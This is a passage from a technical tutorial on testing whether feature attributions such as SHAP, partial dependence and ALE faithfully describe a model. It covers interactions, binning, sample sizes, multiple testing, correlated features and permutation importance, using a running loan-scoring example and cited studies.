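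In the second experiment, Apley added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome and fitted a neural network with ten hidden units. He generated new data and refitted the network 50 times. The networks' cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, close to the limit of about 0.972 that the noise sets even for a perfect model. ALE was close to the true effects every time. Partial dependence was so inaccurate in many of the 50 runs that Apley considers it of little use for understanding the effects. So a high score on real rows doesn't guarantee that a model's predictions are sensible in regions without data.

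The true effects in this simulation are those in the formula that generated the data. The partial dependence curves matched that formula poorly, but they accurately averaged the predictions of the tree and the networks, including predictions in the corners of the feature space, where inputs will hardly ever fall. Interventional SHAP also evaluates the models in those corners, so its dependence plot could disagree with ALE on data like these and still describe the model faithfully.

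### When the average is flat

Goldstein and colleagues also simulated 1,000 rows from the formula

0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · [x₃ ≥ 0]

plus noise, where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. All three features were independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. The effect of x₂ is a slope of −5 in one half of the data and +5 in the other. A boosted tree model learned this, but its partial dependence curve for x₂ was almost flat. Anyone reading only that curve would conclude that the model ignores x₂, while the ICE curves show two bundles of lines crossing each other.

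The interventional SHAP attributions of the formula itself have the right signs but half the size. They are −2.5x₂ where x₃ is negative and 2.5x₂ elsewhere, because x₃ gets the other half of the interaction. Their average is also flat, so it would match partial dependence perfectly, but this match wouldn't show whether the attributions are right in either range of x₃.

When the features are also correlated, even the average effect is ambiguous. Apley considers the model x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The partial dependence of x₁ is zero everywhere, while its ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1). The average interventional SHAP attribution is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, halfway between the two. Apley doesn't think either the partial dependence or the ALE curve is clearly right, and advises against interpreting single-feature effects on their own when interactions are strong.

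### Find regions where the effects agree

A better approach is to split the data into regions where the feature has nearly the same effect in every row. Here are four rows from Goldstein's formula without the noise, with the predictions you get by changing x₂:

| Row | x₁ | x₃ | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.5 | 4.8 | −0.2 | −5.2 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 5.2 | 0.2 | −4.8 |
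| C | −1 | 0.5 | −5.2 | −0.2 | 4.8 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | −4.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, search for such regions with a decision tree. They first centre each ICE curve by subtracting its own mean, which turns rows A and B into 5, 0, −5 and rows C and D into −5, 0, 5. The differences in level due to x₁ disappear. The risk of a group of rows is the sum of squared distances between its centred curves and their average:

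R = Σₖ Σᵢ [ centred curve of row i at xₖ − average centred curve at xₖ ]²

The curves for all four rows average to zero at every point, so each row contributes 25 + 0 + 25 = 50 and the total risk is 200. Splitting on x₁ puts A with C and B with D. Each pair still contains opposite curves, so the total risk stays at 200. Splitting on x₃ puts A with B and C with D. The curves within each pair are identical, so the risk falls to zero. The algorithm tries every feature and every cut point, keeps the split with the lowest total risk, and repeats the search inside each part. It stops when a part has too few rows or when a further split would reduce the risk too little.

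Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on a random forest trained on a similar formula, in which the slope of x₂ depends strongly on x₃ and more weakly on x₁. The first split, on x₃, removed 83.5% of the variation among the curves. Splits on x₁ removed another 14%, and REPID did not split on the three features that had no interaction with x₂. For a random forest trained on real data to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, the average curve falls with age until about 20 and then levels off. REPID's regions show that the predicted chance of survival falls dramatically with age for men in the middle and lower classes, while women in the upper and middle classes have a high predicted chance at any age. These regions account for only 64% of the variation among the age curves, so the effect of age still differs considerably among people within each region.

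REPID handles one feature at a time, so two features usually get different regions. It also relies on ICE curves, so it can split the data because of differences that exist only in unrealistic rows. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents GADGET, a method that addresses both problems. GADGET looks for a single set of regions for several features, and it can use ALE or SHAP dependence as well as partial dependence. In each case it minimises how much the effects of individual rows vary within a region.

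The effector package automates the whole process. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, apply it to a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals. For the hour of the day, the package first splits the data by working day. The network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and one leisure peak on other days, and the average curve mixes these patterns. Further splits by temperature and year reduce the typical distance between individual curves and their average from 96 rentals to 55. The package keeps a split only if it improves a reconstruction of the network's predictions by at least one percentage point of explained variance. It rejects separate splits for the year and working-day features because the split for the hour already covers the same interactions.

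Once you have regions, you can repeat the comparison with the attributions inside each one. For SHAP, it helps to recompute the attributions, filling in absent features only from rows in the same region. In Goldstein's example, recomputing changes the attribution where x₃ is positive from 2.5x₂ to 5x₂, which matches the model's slope there. The comparison should use different rows from those used to choose the regions, since a search over many cut points will find some that fit by luck.

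### Stratified partial dependence

Stratified partial dependence (StratPD) doesn't use a model at all. Parr and Wilson (2020), in *Technical Report*, designed it for analysts who want to know how a feature relates to an outcome but have no wish to build a predictive model. The method fits a decision tree to the outcome using all the features except the one of interest. It ignores the tree's predictions and uses its leaves as strata, since rows in the same leaf tend to have similar values of the other features. (Earlier work on random forests used leaves in much the same way, to shuffle a feature only among similar rows.)

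Within each leaf, StratPD sorts the rows by the feature of interest and divides each change in the average outcome by the change in the feature to get a slope. At each feature value, it averages the slopes from all the leaves that cover that value, then adds up the averages to form a curve, much like ALE. For categorical features, it compares the categories' average outcomes within each leaf and merges the differences across leaves, weighted by the number of rows in each category.

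Parr and Wilson tested this on a simulated population of 2,000 people. Half are women, half of the women are pregnant, and pregnancy adds exactly 40 pounds to body weight. The categorical version of StratPD recovered the 40 pounds. Partial dependence, SHAP and ALE, all applied to a random forest, gave 30. These three methods rely on the forest's predictions for pregnant men, who don't exist in the data, while StratPD compares only people in the data.

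If the goal is to learn how the data arose, the right answer is 40, not 30. But the same experiment would be misleading as a test of faithfulness. If the forest adds 40 pounds for women and about 20 for men, 30 is its correct average effect, and an attribution based on 40 would misdescribe what the forest does over the whole population.

StratPD can't test faithfulness by itself because its curve doesn't depend on the model. If the bank removed the second card from its formula, a StratPD curve computed from past repayments wouldn't change, but the faithful attribution of C would drop to zero. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, a paper that builds on StratPD, describes SHAP giving meaningfully different feature rankings for four models trained on the same housing data. The paper treats this as a reason to compute a feature's impact from the data instead, but faithful attributions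 should differ if the models use the data differently.

StratPD is still useful alongside a curve computed from the model, such as its ALE curve. If the two curves disagree, the model may have learned the relationship badly, or one of the estimates may be poor. Neither possibility counts against an attribution that agrees with ALE. You could also run StratPD on the model's predictions instead of the outcomes. It then becomes the stratified comparison from the start of this section, with a tree defining the strata and no need to query the model on altered rows.

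Either way, the method works poorly with near-duplicate features. If the loan data recorded each balance in both dollars and euros, holding one fixed would leave almost no variation in the other. Both curves could be flat even if the balance determined most of the score. Parr and Wilson reduce this problem by using the leaves of a random forest. The forest considers only some of the features at each split, so some leaves still contain a range of balances.

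## Choose the slices and handle value ranges with few data

Holding more features fixed, or cutting the sliced feature more finely, leaves fewer rows in each slice. If a slice has too few rows, its average depends mostly on which applicants happened to fall into it, but if it is too wide, the average hides how the model's behavior varies within it.

### Where to cut

A numerical feature can be cut into bins of equal width or bins with equal numbers of rows. Suppose the bank recorded balances in dollars, and 950 of the 1,000 applicants owe less than $8,000 while the largest balance is $40,000. Five bins of equal width would put 950 people in the first bin and the other 50 in the remaining four. Five bins of 200 people each would have equally reliable averages, but the last would extend to $40,000 even though three quarters of the people in it owe less than $8,000.

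Bins with equal counts are the better default. Economists call a plot of binned averages a binscatter. *On Binscatter* (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2024) presents methods for choosing the bins and measuring the uncertainty of the averages. A companion article on their software (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2024) describes a command that picks the number of bins from the data and uses equal counts by default. Whichever rule you use, it is better to plot each average at the mean feature value of the rows in the bin than at the bin's midpoint. The midpoint of that last bin would be above $20,000, and hardly anyone in the bin has a value that high.

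Wider bins reduce variance but increase bias. Suppose a model's prediction rises by 0.01 for each year of age, and 1,000 applicants are spread evenly between ages 20 and 60. Other features cause the predictions within each bin to vary with a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Bin width | Rows per bin | Error at the bin's edges | 95% margin of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25 | 0.005 | 0.078 |
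| 4 years | 100 | 0.02 | 0.039 |
| 10 years | 250 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 20 years | 500 | 0.10 | 0.018 |

The third column shows the bias from using one average for the whole bin. Halving the bin width halves this bias but makes the margin about 1.4 times as large.

The bias is less harmful than it looks when you compare predictions with attributions, because averaging over the same rows blurs both curves in the same way. The greater danger is that a wide bin hides a disagreement between them. If the model's prediction jumps at age 32 and the attribution jumps at 38, a bin from 30 to 40 could show the same average for both.

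Bins that still have too few rows should be merged with a neighbour until they reach a minimum count. The merges should be based only on the counts and chosen before looking at the predictions, because otherwise they may hide a disagreement. Rare categories can go into an "other" group, though its average then describes a mixture of categories. Equal-count bins also need merging when many rows share one value. For example, if 60% of applicants have a balance of exactly zero, several cut points will be zero.

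### Tails and gaps

The end of a dependence plot is often based on only two or three rows. A smoothed line drawn through the dots continues to the last one, and its final bend looks as well supported as the part based on hundreds of rows. The simplest way to avoid misleading readers is to put a histogram of the feature under the curve or print the number of rows above each bin. You can also stop the curve at, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles and show the remaining rows as separate dots.

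The estimate for a very thin slice can look more certain than it is. If the slice holds only three applicants and they all fall into the same leaf of a decision tree, they get the same prediction, so the standard deviation and the calculated margin are both zero. Using the standard deviation from the neighbouring bins is safer for such slices.

ALE curves have a further problem at the ends because they add up the changes from left to right, so an error in one bin carries over into all later bins. With 20 bins of 50 rows, and changes that vary within each bin with a standard deviation of 0.02, the curve's standard error before centring grows from 0.003 after the first bin to 0.013 after the last. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) leaves the first and last grid points out of its comparison of partial dependence and ALE because of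 such boundary effects.

Gaps in the middle of the range are easier to miss. If the bank's customers owe either less than $2,000 or more than $5,000, a smoothed curve still passes through $3,500, but its height there comes from the smoothing method. The model returns a prediction for $3,500, but no real row shows what it is. A tree model's prediction might jump at $2,100 or at $4,900 without changing the prediction for any customer. The slice plot should therefore have a break between $2,000 and $5,000. Equal-count bins can hide the gap because one of them will usually straddle it, so it helps to check the histogram before choosing the cuts.

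If a bin straddles a gap, ALE also moves rows across the gap, into combinations of values that may not exist. *RHALE* (2023) describes a version of ALE that instead uses the model's derivative at each real row, so bins can be wide without creating unrealistic rows. However, the model has to be differentiable, which rules out ordinary tree models.

### How many rows a slice needs

The scores of the 1,000 loan applicants have a standard deviation of about 0.21, so 0.20 is a reasonable figure to plan with. If a slice has n rows and the predictions in it have standard deviation σ, the 95% margin of the average is

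1.96 × σ / √n

With σ = 0.20, the margin is about 0.02 for 400 rows and 0.12 for 10 rows, or closer to 0.14 for 10 rows if you allow for having estimated σ from those same few rows. Solving the formula for the number of rows shows that a margin of 0.05 takes at least 62 rows and a margin of 0.02 takes at least 385. The margin applies only when the rows represent a larger group, such as future applicants, because the average is exact for the rows themselves.

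The formula assumes independent rows. If some applicants appear in several rows, the slice contains less information than the same number of independent rows would, so it is better to count applicants than rows.

A comparison needs more rows than a single average because both slices are uncertain. The standard error of the gap between two independent slices is

√( σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂ )

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the usual 5% level, the gap must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For slices of equal size and spread, this gives

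n = 2σ² × 2.8² / δ²

rows in each. With σ = 0.20 and δ = 0.05, the size of the second card's effect, n is about 250, so the comparison needs 500 rows in all.

Finding no difference between the slices and the attribution doesn't show that they agree. If the attribution implies a gap of 0.05 and the slices give 0.05 ± 0.07, the result is consistent with the attribution, but also with a gap of zero or 0.10. Supporting an attribution requires deciding beforehand how large an error is tolerable, then collecting enough rows for the whole interval to fit inside that tolerance. A margin of 0.02 on the gap takes about 770 rows in each slice.

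Paired changes require far fewer rows, because the other features' contributions cancel within each row. In the loan model, where every change is 0.05, a single row is enough. If the changes varied between rows with a standard deviation of 0.05, you would need roughly 0.05² × 2.8² / 0.05², or 8 rows, instead of 500.

The saving is smaller when interactions are strong, because these make such changes vary between rows, as Heiß and colleagues show for both partial dependence and ALE. In the variant that adds 0.40 only for applicants with both features, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.19, and matching the precision of two slices of 250 takes about 115 rows.

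### What a second slicing feature costs

Slicing the loan data on the card alone gives groups of 400 and 600. Adding the balance splits them into four cells:

| | No second card | Second card |
|---|---|---|
| Low balance | 540 | 100 |
| High balance | 60 | 300 |

In the two-feature loan model, everyone in a cell has the same score, so even a small cell gives an exact average. A real scoring model would use a dozen other features, so scores would vary within each cell. If their standard deviation is 0.20, the gap among people with high balances is 0.05 ± 0.055, which can't be distinguished from zero. The gap among people with low balances is 0.05 ± 0.043, which is only just distinguishable from zero.

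The average of the two gaps, weighted by the numbers of people with high and low balances, is 0.05 ± 0.034. So cells with few people can still contribute to a useful overall estimate, although each provides little information on its own. Adding a third yes-or-no feature that one applicant in ten has would leave about six people in the smallest cell.

Some published examples use very small minimum counts. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how slicing tools work by dividing 16 imaginary loan applicants into slices of at least four people. The model's accuracy is 50% for men aged 30 to 50, which means it was right about two of the four. An exact 95% interval for that accuracy runs from 7% to 93%, so a minimum of four would be far too low for an audit, though it is fine for a worked example.

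### Rows, attributions and refits

The margins so far cover only the choice of rows. The attributions can also contain estimation error, and a model trained again on other data would make different predictions. People often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the result varies. What it measures depends on which steps you repeat:

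| What you redraw | What you keep | What the variation measures |
|---|---|---|
| The rows being sliced, with their stored predictions and attributions | The model and every attribution | Error from sampling rows |
| The explainer's background rows or random feature orders | The model and the rows being explained | Error in estimating the attributions |
| The training data, fitting a new model each time | The training procedure | Differences between trained models, plus any other step you repeat |

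Error in the attributions is easy to overlook because adding rows may not reduce it. Interventional SHAP usually fills in absent features from a sample of background rows. Suppose it uses 100 loan applicants, and 42 of them have a high balance instead of the expected 36. The attribution of H becomes 0.232 instead of 0.256 for everyone with a high balance, and −0.168 instead of −0.144 for everyone else. A bootstrap of the stored attributions would show no variation within either slice, because all the values in a slice are wrong by the same amount. The gap between the slices is still exactly 0.40, because in an additive model a poor background sample shifts a feature's whole curve up or down. This is a good reason to compare the gaps between slices rather than the attribution values themselves. With interactions, the gap can be wrong too.

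To estimate this error, keep the model and rows fixed and run the explainer several times with new background samples and random seeds.

*Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values* (Cook, Modig and Palmer, 2024) resamples the data, fits a new model and recomputes partial dependence each time. The resulting band includes variation from both row sampling and differences between models. That is appropriate for economists who want to draw conclusions about house prices. But if the bank wants to know whether an attribution describes the model it already uses, the behaviour of other models it might have trained is irrelevant, so a wide retraining band doesn't excuse a mismatch between the attribution and that model.

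Intervals from refitted models are also often too narrow. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, simulated data from two formulas and trained linear models, trees and random forests 15 times on resamples of one dataset. Their nominal 95% intervals for partial dependence contained the training procedure's average curve only 33% to 59% of the time. The refits share much of their data, so they resemble each other more than models trained on fresh samples would.

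The correction they tested replaces the usual 1/m in the variance, where m is the number of refits, with

1/m + (test rows / training rows)

With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2% of the rows, this makes the interval about three times as wide. Coverage rose to between 80% and 98%. More refits don't fix the problem, because they shrink the interval without adding any data. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15.

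They also tested bands that accounted for uncertainty about the model but not for the sampling of rows. For a correctly specified linear model, those bands contained the true curve about 35% of the time.

Filling in missing values adds another source of error. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) found that confidence intervals were generally too narrow when each missing value was filled in once and treated as known. Creating several completed datasets and combining the results usually helped. Golchian and Wright also deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of 1,599 wines and replaced them with averages. The model's squared error rose only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the estimated importance of alcohol, the top feature, was far too low.

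### Errors in partial dependence and ALE

Heiß and colleagues split the error of an effect curve into bias and variance from the model, and bias and variance from estimating the curve. The variance from sampling n rows is proportional to 1/n for partial dependence but closer to K/n for ALE with K equal-count bins, because each step of the ALE curve uses only the rows in its own bin.

The difference was large in one of their simulations. They trained a well-tuned boosted tree model on 80% of 1,250 rows and estimated the curves at 100 grid points from the remaining 250, which leaves about 2.5 rows per ALE bin. For a feature with a linear effect, the variance from sampling rows was 0.065 for ALE and 0.0006 for partial dependence. When they used all 1,250 rows for both training and the curves, the variances were 0.0075 and 0.0001. Some of their ALE variance estimates were unstable, so the ratio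 between the methods is only approximate. But 100 bins are too many for 250 rows, and some may be empty, which also biases the curve.

Heiß and colleagues conclude that using the training rows is safe and often preferable, because any resulting bias was negligible compared with the benefit of more data. They measured error against the formula that generated the data, in settings with at most seven features. Their result is a good reason to use training rows for an ALE curve when the held-out set is small, but a curve built from attributions still has to be tested on rows that weren't used to build it.

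They also recommend cross-validation, which here means averaging the curves of five models trained on different parts of the data. This reduced the error most for overfitted models. Averaging is less suitable for testing an attribution, because the averaged curve doesn't describe any of the five models or the one in use.

### Searching many slices

If you test eight slices at the 5% level and the attribution is right in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, assuming the tests are independent. With 20 slices it is 64%. A plot has the same problem when each bin has its own 95% interval, because on average one interval in 20 will miss the true value. The documentation for *Package {binsreg}* lists uniform bands, which are wide enough to cover the whole curve at the stated confidence level, and tests for comparing groups.

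Automated searches can go through thousands of slices. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool that looks for groups in which a model makes unusually large errors. It defines a slice as all rows that meet a condition or a combination of conditions, such as "country is Germany and gender is male". Before searching, it divides numerical features into ranges. One version of the search grows a decision tree. The other tries each condition alone, then pairs of conditions, and so on, without subdividing any slice it has already flagged.

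For each candidate, Slice Finder compares the average loss, a measure of prediction error, with the average in the rest of the data. The slice has to pass two tests. In Welch's t-test, the difference in loss is divided by its standard error, using the same formula as for the gap between two slices. The effect size measures the difference against the spread of losses among individual rows:

√2 × (loss in slice − loss elsewhere) / √( σ₁² + σ₂² )

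Both a significance test and an effect size test are needed because almost any difference is statistically significant in a big enough dataset. In the census data that Chung and colleagues use, a model predicting income has an average loss of 0.41 for 20,000 men and 0.22 for 10,000 women. If losses vary about equally in both groups, the difference is more than 20 standard errors, yet the effect size is only 0.28, on a scale where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

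Small slices have the opposite problem. The slice with the largest effect size (1.07) among the top five from the decision-tree search on these data contained five people. Chung and colleagues assumed for that comparison that every slice was significant, so the significance test could not have removed it.

Slice Finder uses alpha-investing to limit false discoveries. The search starts with an error budget, spends some of it on each test, and earns some back whenever a test finds a significant slice. Slice Finder tests larger slices first and spends heavily on the early tests, on the assumption that most real problems turn up there. The method keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all discoveries. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so it requires that number in advance and becomes very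 strict when the number is large. Chung and colleagues compare the methods on the census data, but they contradict themselves about how many false discoveries Bonferroni allows. A better argument for alpha-investing is that an analyst can keep searching without knowing how many tests will follow. Of the 12 slicing methods that Godfrey and colleagues survey, only Slice Finder tests for significance.

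A high loss is evidence against the model, not the attribution, but Chung and colleagues note that the search also works with other scores. To test attributions, you could score each row by how far its paired change is from the change the attribution implies. In the variant of the loan model, if you summarised the card's effect as 0.144 for everybody, the largest errors would be among people with high balances, for whom the model's score changes by 0.40.

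Even a properly controlled search exaggerates the effects it finds, because it selects slices whose results are extreme partly by chance in this sample. It is best to write down the cuts, the minimum count and the tolerated error before looking at any results. If you do search, you should use one part of the data to find suspicious slices and another to test them, and report how many slices you searched. With three slices to confirm, a Bonferroni correction means testing each at 1.7%.

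Splitting the loan data in half would leave about 30 people in the smallest cell. But new data is easier to get for this test than for most, because the test uses the model's predictions and not the loan outcomes. The bank could use new applications as soon as they arrive, without waiting years to learn whether the loans were repaid.

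## Allow for correlated features in the attribution itself

Correlated features cause problems for attribution methods as well as for the tests that check them. Interventional SHAP and partial dependence run the model on combinations of feature values that rarely occur in the data, where its output can be very inaccurate, as in Apley's simulation. Other methods use only realistic combinations, but they can credit a feature with the effects of other variables correlated with it.

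### Two ways to fill in a missing balance

The two versions of SHAP differ only in which rows supply the features outside a set S. If x_S stands for the applicant's own values of the features in S, and X_R for the remaining features, the two definitions of v(S) are

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Some papers call the interventional version "off-manifold" and the conditional one "observational" or "on-manifold". To value the set containing only the second card, interventional SHAP gives a card to all 1,000 loan applicants and leaves their balances alone, so 36% of them have a high balance. Conditional SHAP averages over the 400 people who really have a card, and 75% of those have a high balance. For the applicant with both features, the values are:

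| Features kept | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| C | 0.294 | 0.450 |
| H | 0.520 | 0.542 |
| C and H | 0.550 | 0.550 |

Under the conditional definition, C contributes 0.186 if it comes first and 0.008 if it comes after H, which averages to 0.097. H contributes 0.278 if it comes first and 0.100 if it comes after C, which averages to 0.189. The interventional attributions were 0.03 for C and 0.256 for H. Both pairs add up to 0.286, so you can't tell from the sum which definition someone used.

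If the bank removes C from its formula, leaving 0.10 + 0.40H, interventional SHAP gives C an attribution of zero. Conditional SHAP still gives it 0.078, because knowing that someone has a card raises the expected score from 0.244 to 0.40, and C gets half of that rise.

You can also use this to find out quickly which version a piece of software computes. You build a small linear model that ignores a column correlated with the ones it uses, then see whether the ignored column gets an attribution. This is worth checking because software may not compute the version its label suggests. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested Tree SHAP, an algorithm for tree models, and found that its values roughly tracked the interventional ones.

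### Slice averages favour conditional SHAP

The conditional value of a set containing one feature is that feature's slice average, such as the 0.450 for C. A raw comparison therefore favours conditional SHAP by construction, even when the model ignores the feature:

| Difference between having a card and not | Model's scores | Interventional attribution of C | Conditional attribution of C |
|---|---|---|---|
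| Loan model, all applicants | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.169 |
| Loan model, same balance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| C removed, all applicants | 0.26 | 0 | 0.13 |
| C removed, same balance | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Among applicants with the same balance, the difference in conditional SHAP values is always halfway between the raw slice gap and the feature's own effect, here (0.31 + 0.05)/2 = 0.18. Conditional SHAP therefore agrees better with the raw slices but fails the stratified comparison. An analyst who chose an attribution method by its agreement with raw slices would choose the one whose attributions include the confounding.

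For a linear model b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ whose features are standard normal with correlation ρ, the conditional attribution of x₁ works out as

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

The first term is the interventional attribution, and the second moves credit between the features. Chen and colleagues use the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and explain a row where all three features equal 1. If only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, their attributions under the formula are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. When ρ is 0.9, these are 2.45 and 2.55, so a reader could hardly tell that one coefficient is 50% larger than the other.

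### True to the model or true to the data

The two sides disagree about whether two functions that give the same output on every realistic row are the same model. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two binary features that are always equal, and are 1 half the time, and a model that returns x₁. When both features are 1, the interventional attributions are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the conditional attributions are 0.25 each. If the model returns x₂ instead, the predictions on real rows and the conditional attributions stay the same, but the interventional attributions swap.

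Janzing and colleagues consider the swap correct because typing a different x₁ into the first program changes its output and typing a different x₂ doesn't. They also ran experiments on linear models, including 1,000 runs with smartphone sensor readings, in which conditional SHAP had clearly larger errors. But they measured error against the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the interventional attribution of a linear model. The experiments therefore show how much the two versions can differ, but the case for the interventional one has to rest on the argument about programs.

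Frye and colleagues think an explanation shouldn't depend on how a model behaves where there are no data. They trained a neural network to predict from census records who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Interventional SHAP gave sex an average attribution of zero in the retrained network, while conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly. A company could retrain a discriminatory model in the same way to get it past an auditor who looks only at interventional attributions.

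This is a good reason not to treat an interventional attribution of zero as proof of fairness. It is weaker evidence that the zero is unfaithful, since the second network had largely stopped using that input and was getting similar results from other inputs. Conditional SHAP can't distinguish these cases either. In the loan example, it gives C 0.097 when the model uses C and 0.078 when it doesn't. The raw gap in average scores between women and men answers the auditor's question more directly than either kind of SHAP.

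The other example from Frye and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They simulated 10,000 rows with 20 features. In a normal row, all 20 features lie near 0 or all lie near 1. In the 1% of rows that are outliers, the first five features lie near the opposite value from the rest. A standard outlier detector classified every row correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features got the five largest attributions. Interventional SHAP was wrong for a quarter of outliers when the features had little noise and for two thirds when they had the most. Conditional SHAP was wrong far less often.

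Interventional SHAP did badly here because filling in features from random rows mixes values near 0 with values near 1, which creates outliers that weren't in the data. The explanation then compares a real outlier with artificial ones. The scoring slightly favors conditional SHAP, since the detector responds to a disagreement between five features and fifteen, and changing the fifteen would also make the row normal. Still, most people who ask why a row was flagged would want to know about the five features.

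Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, and they favour interventional SHAP for refused loan applicants. In their LendingClub test, setting the features with the highest interventional attributions to their averages lowered the predicted log odds of default much more than doing the same for those with the highest conditional attributions. This result is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, because setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly its interventional attribution.

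For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity data and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP assigned importance to genes the lasso had left out. Interventional SHAP did about as well when they used an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP values took six hours on a laptop.

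If "faithful" means describing how the model uses its inputs, interventional SHAP fits that definition better than conditional SHAP, which measures what a feature's value reveals about the prediction. The remaining objection to interventional SHAP is that it describes the model partly by its behaviour on rows that will never occur.

### What shuffling a column does to a flexible model

Permutation importance, a much older method, has the same weakness, and researchers have studied it there in more detail. It shuffles one column of the data, runs the model again and records how much the prediction error rises:

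importance of feature j = average loss with column j shuffled − average loss on the original rows

Shuffling C in the loan data would raise the number of people with a high balance and no second card from 60 to about 216. This is harmless because all four combinations already occur and the formula is equally valid for each. In other data, shuffling can produce combinations that never occur in the original data, such as the pregnant men in Parr and Wilson's test.

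Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (a later version adds Zhou as third author), simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features have a coefficient of 1, and the others have coefficients from 0 to 1.5. Hooker and Mentch correlated only x₁ and x₂, and trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on 2,000 rows. With no correlation, all three kinds of model gave the correct ranking. With a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance in the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the other features with a coefficient of 1, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is 1.2.

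The linear models kept the correct ranking. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected importance, summed over rows, is

2bⱼ² Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − mean of xⱼ)²

which doesn't involve any other feature. So correlation alone doesn't distort permutation importance. It takes correlation together with a model flexible enough to behave differently outside the data.

To show how this happens, they trained forests on an outcome that depends only on x₁, which is strongly correlated with x₂. No training row combines a large x₁ with a small x₂. In that empty corner, a tree predicts the average of whichever training rows share the leaf. In some trees those rows have large values of both features, and in others they have small values of both. The forest averages the trees, so its prediction in the corner varies with x₂. Shuffling x₂ moves many rows into empty corners like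 this one, which changes their predictions and makes x₂ appear important.

Like partial dependence in Apley's simulation, the score accurately describes the forest, including in the corners, but it is a poor guide to how the forest behaves on the rows it is likely to receive.

Attributions can become absurd when a model extrapolates steeply. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston housing data, where prices are in thousands of dollars. The model explained about 92% of the variance in held-out rows. For one entry with a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP gave the property-tax rate an attribution of 448. The attributions still had to sum to roughly −16, the difference between this prediction and the average, so other features got huge negative values. One of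 the predictions used to compute this attribution was a house price of about −1,000. For a random forest on the same data, extrapolation had much less effect on the permutation importances.

### Shuffle within subgroups

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among rows that are similar in the other features. Molnar, König and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*, do this with a decision tree:

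1. On the training rows, fit a tree that predicts feature j from the other features.
2. Sort the test rows into the tree's leaves. Each leaf is a subgroup.
3. Shuffle feature j within each subgroup, run the model and record the rise in loss. Repeat this several times and take the average.
4. Average the results over the subgroups, weighted by their numbers of rows.

In the loan data, the tree for C would split on H, which gives the two strata used earlier. The method is useful when nobody knows in advance which features to stratify on. Its tree predicts the feature itself, whereas StratPD's tree predicts the outcome. The aim is to find groups in which the feature is unrelated to the others, so that shuffling it within a group creates no unusual rows.

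Molnar and colleagues tested this on simulated data for which they could calculate the correct conditional importance of x₁. They compared it with predicting x₁ from the other features and adding a random residual, with knockoffs (artificial copies of features that preserve their correlations), and with ordinary shuffling. The mean squared errors for 3,000 rows and ten features, when they applied each method to the true formula, were:

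| How x₁ depends on the others | Subgroups | Prediction plus residual | Knockoffs | Ordinary shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Linearly on one feature | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 37.4 |
| Linearly on nine features | 901 | 141 | 811 | 1,548 |
| Through thresholds on two features | 1.00 | 145 | 627 | 1,156 |

Subgroups performed by far the best where the dependence had thresholds, which a tree captures easily. They performed poorly where the feature depended on many others. Even a single linear relationship leaves some correlation inside each leaf. Molnar and colleagues recommend predicting the feature with a random forest when it depends on many others, and using subgroups otherwise.

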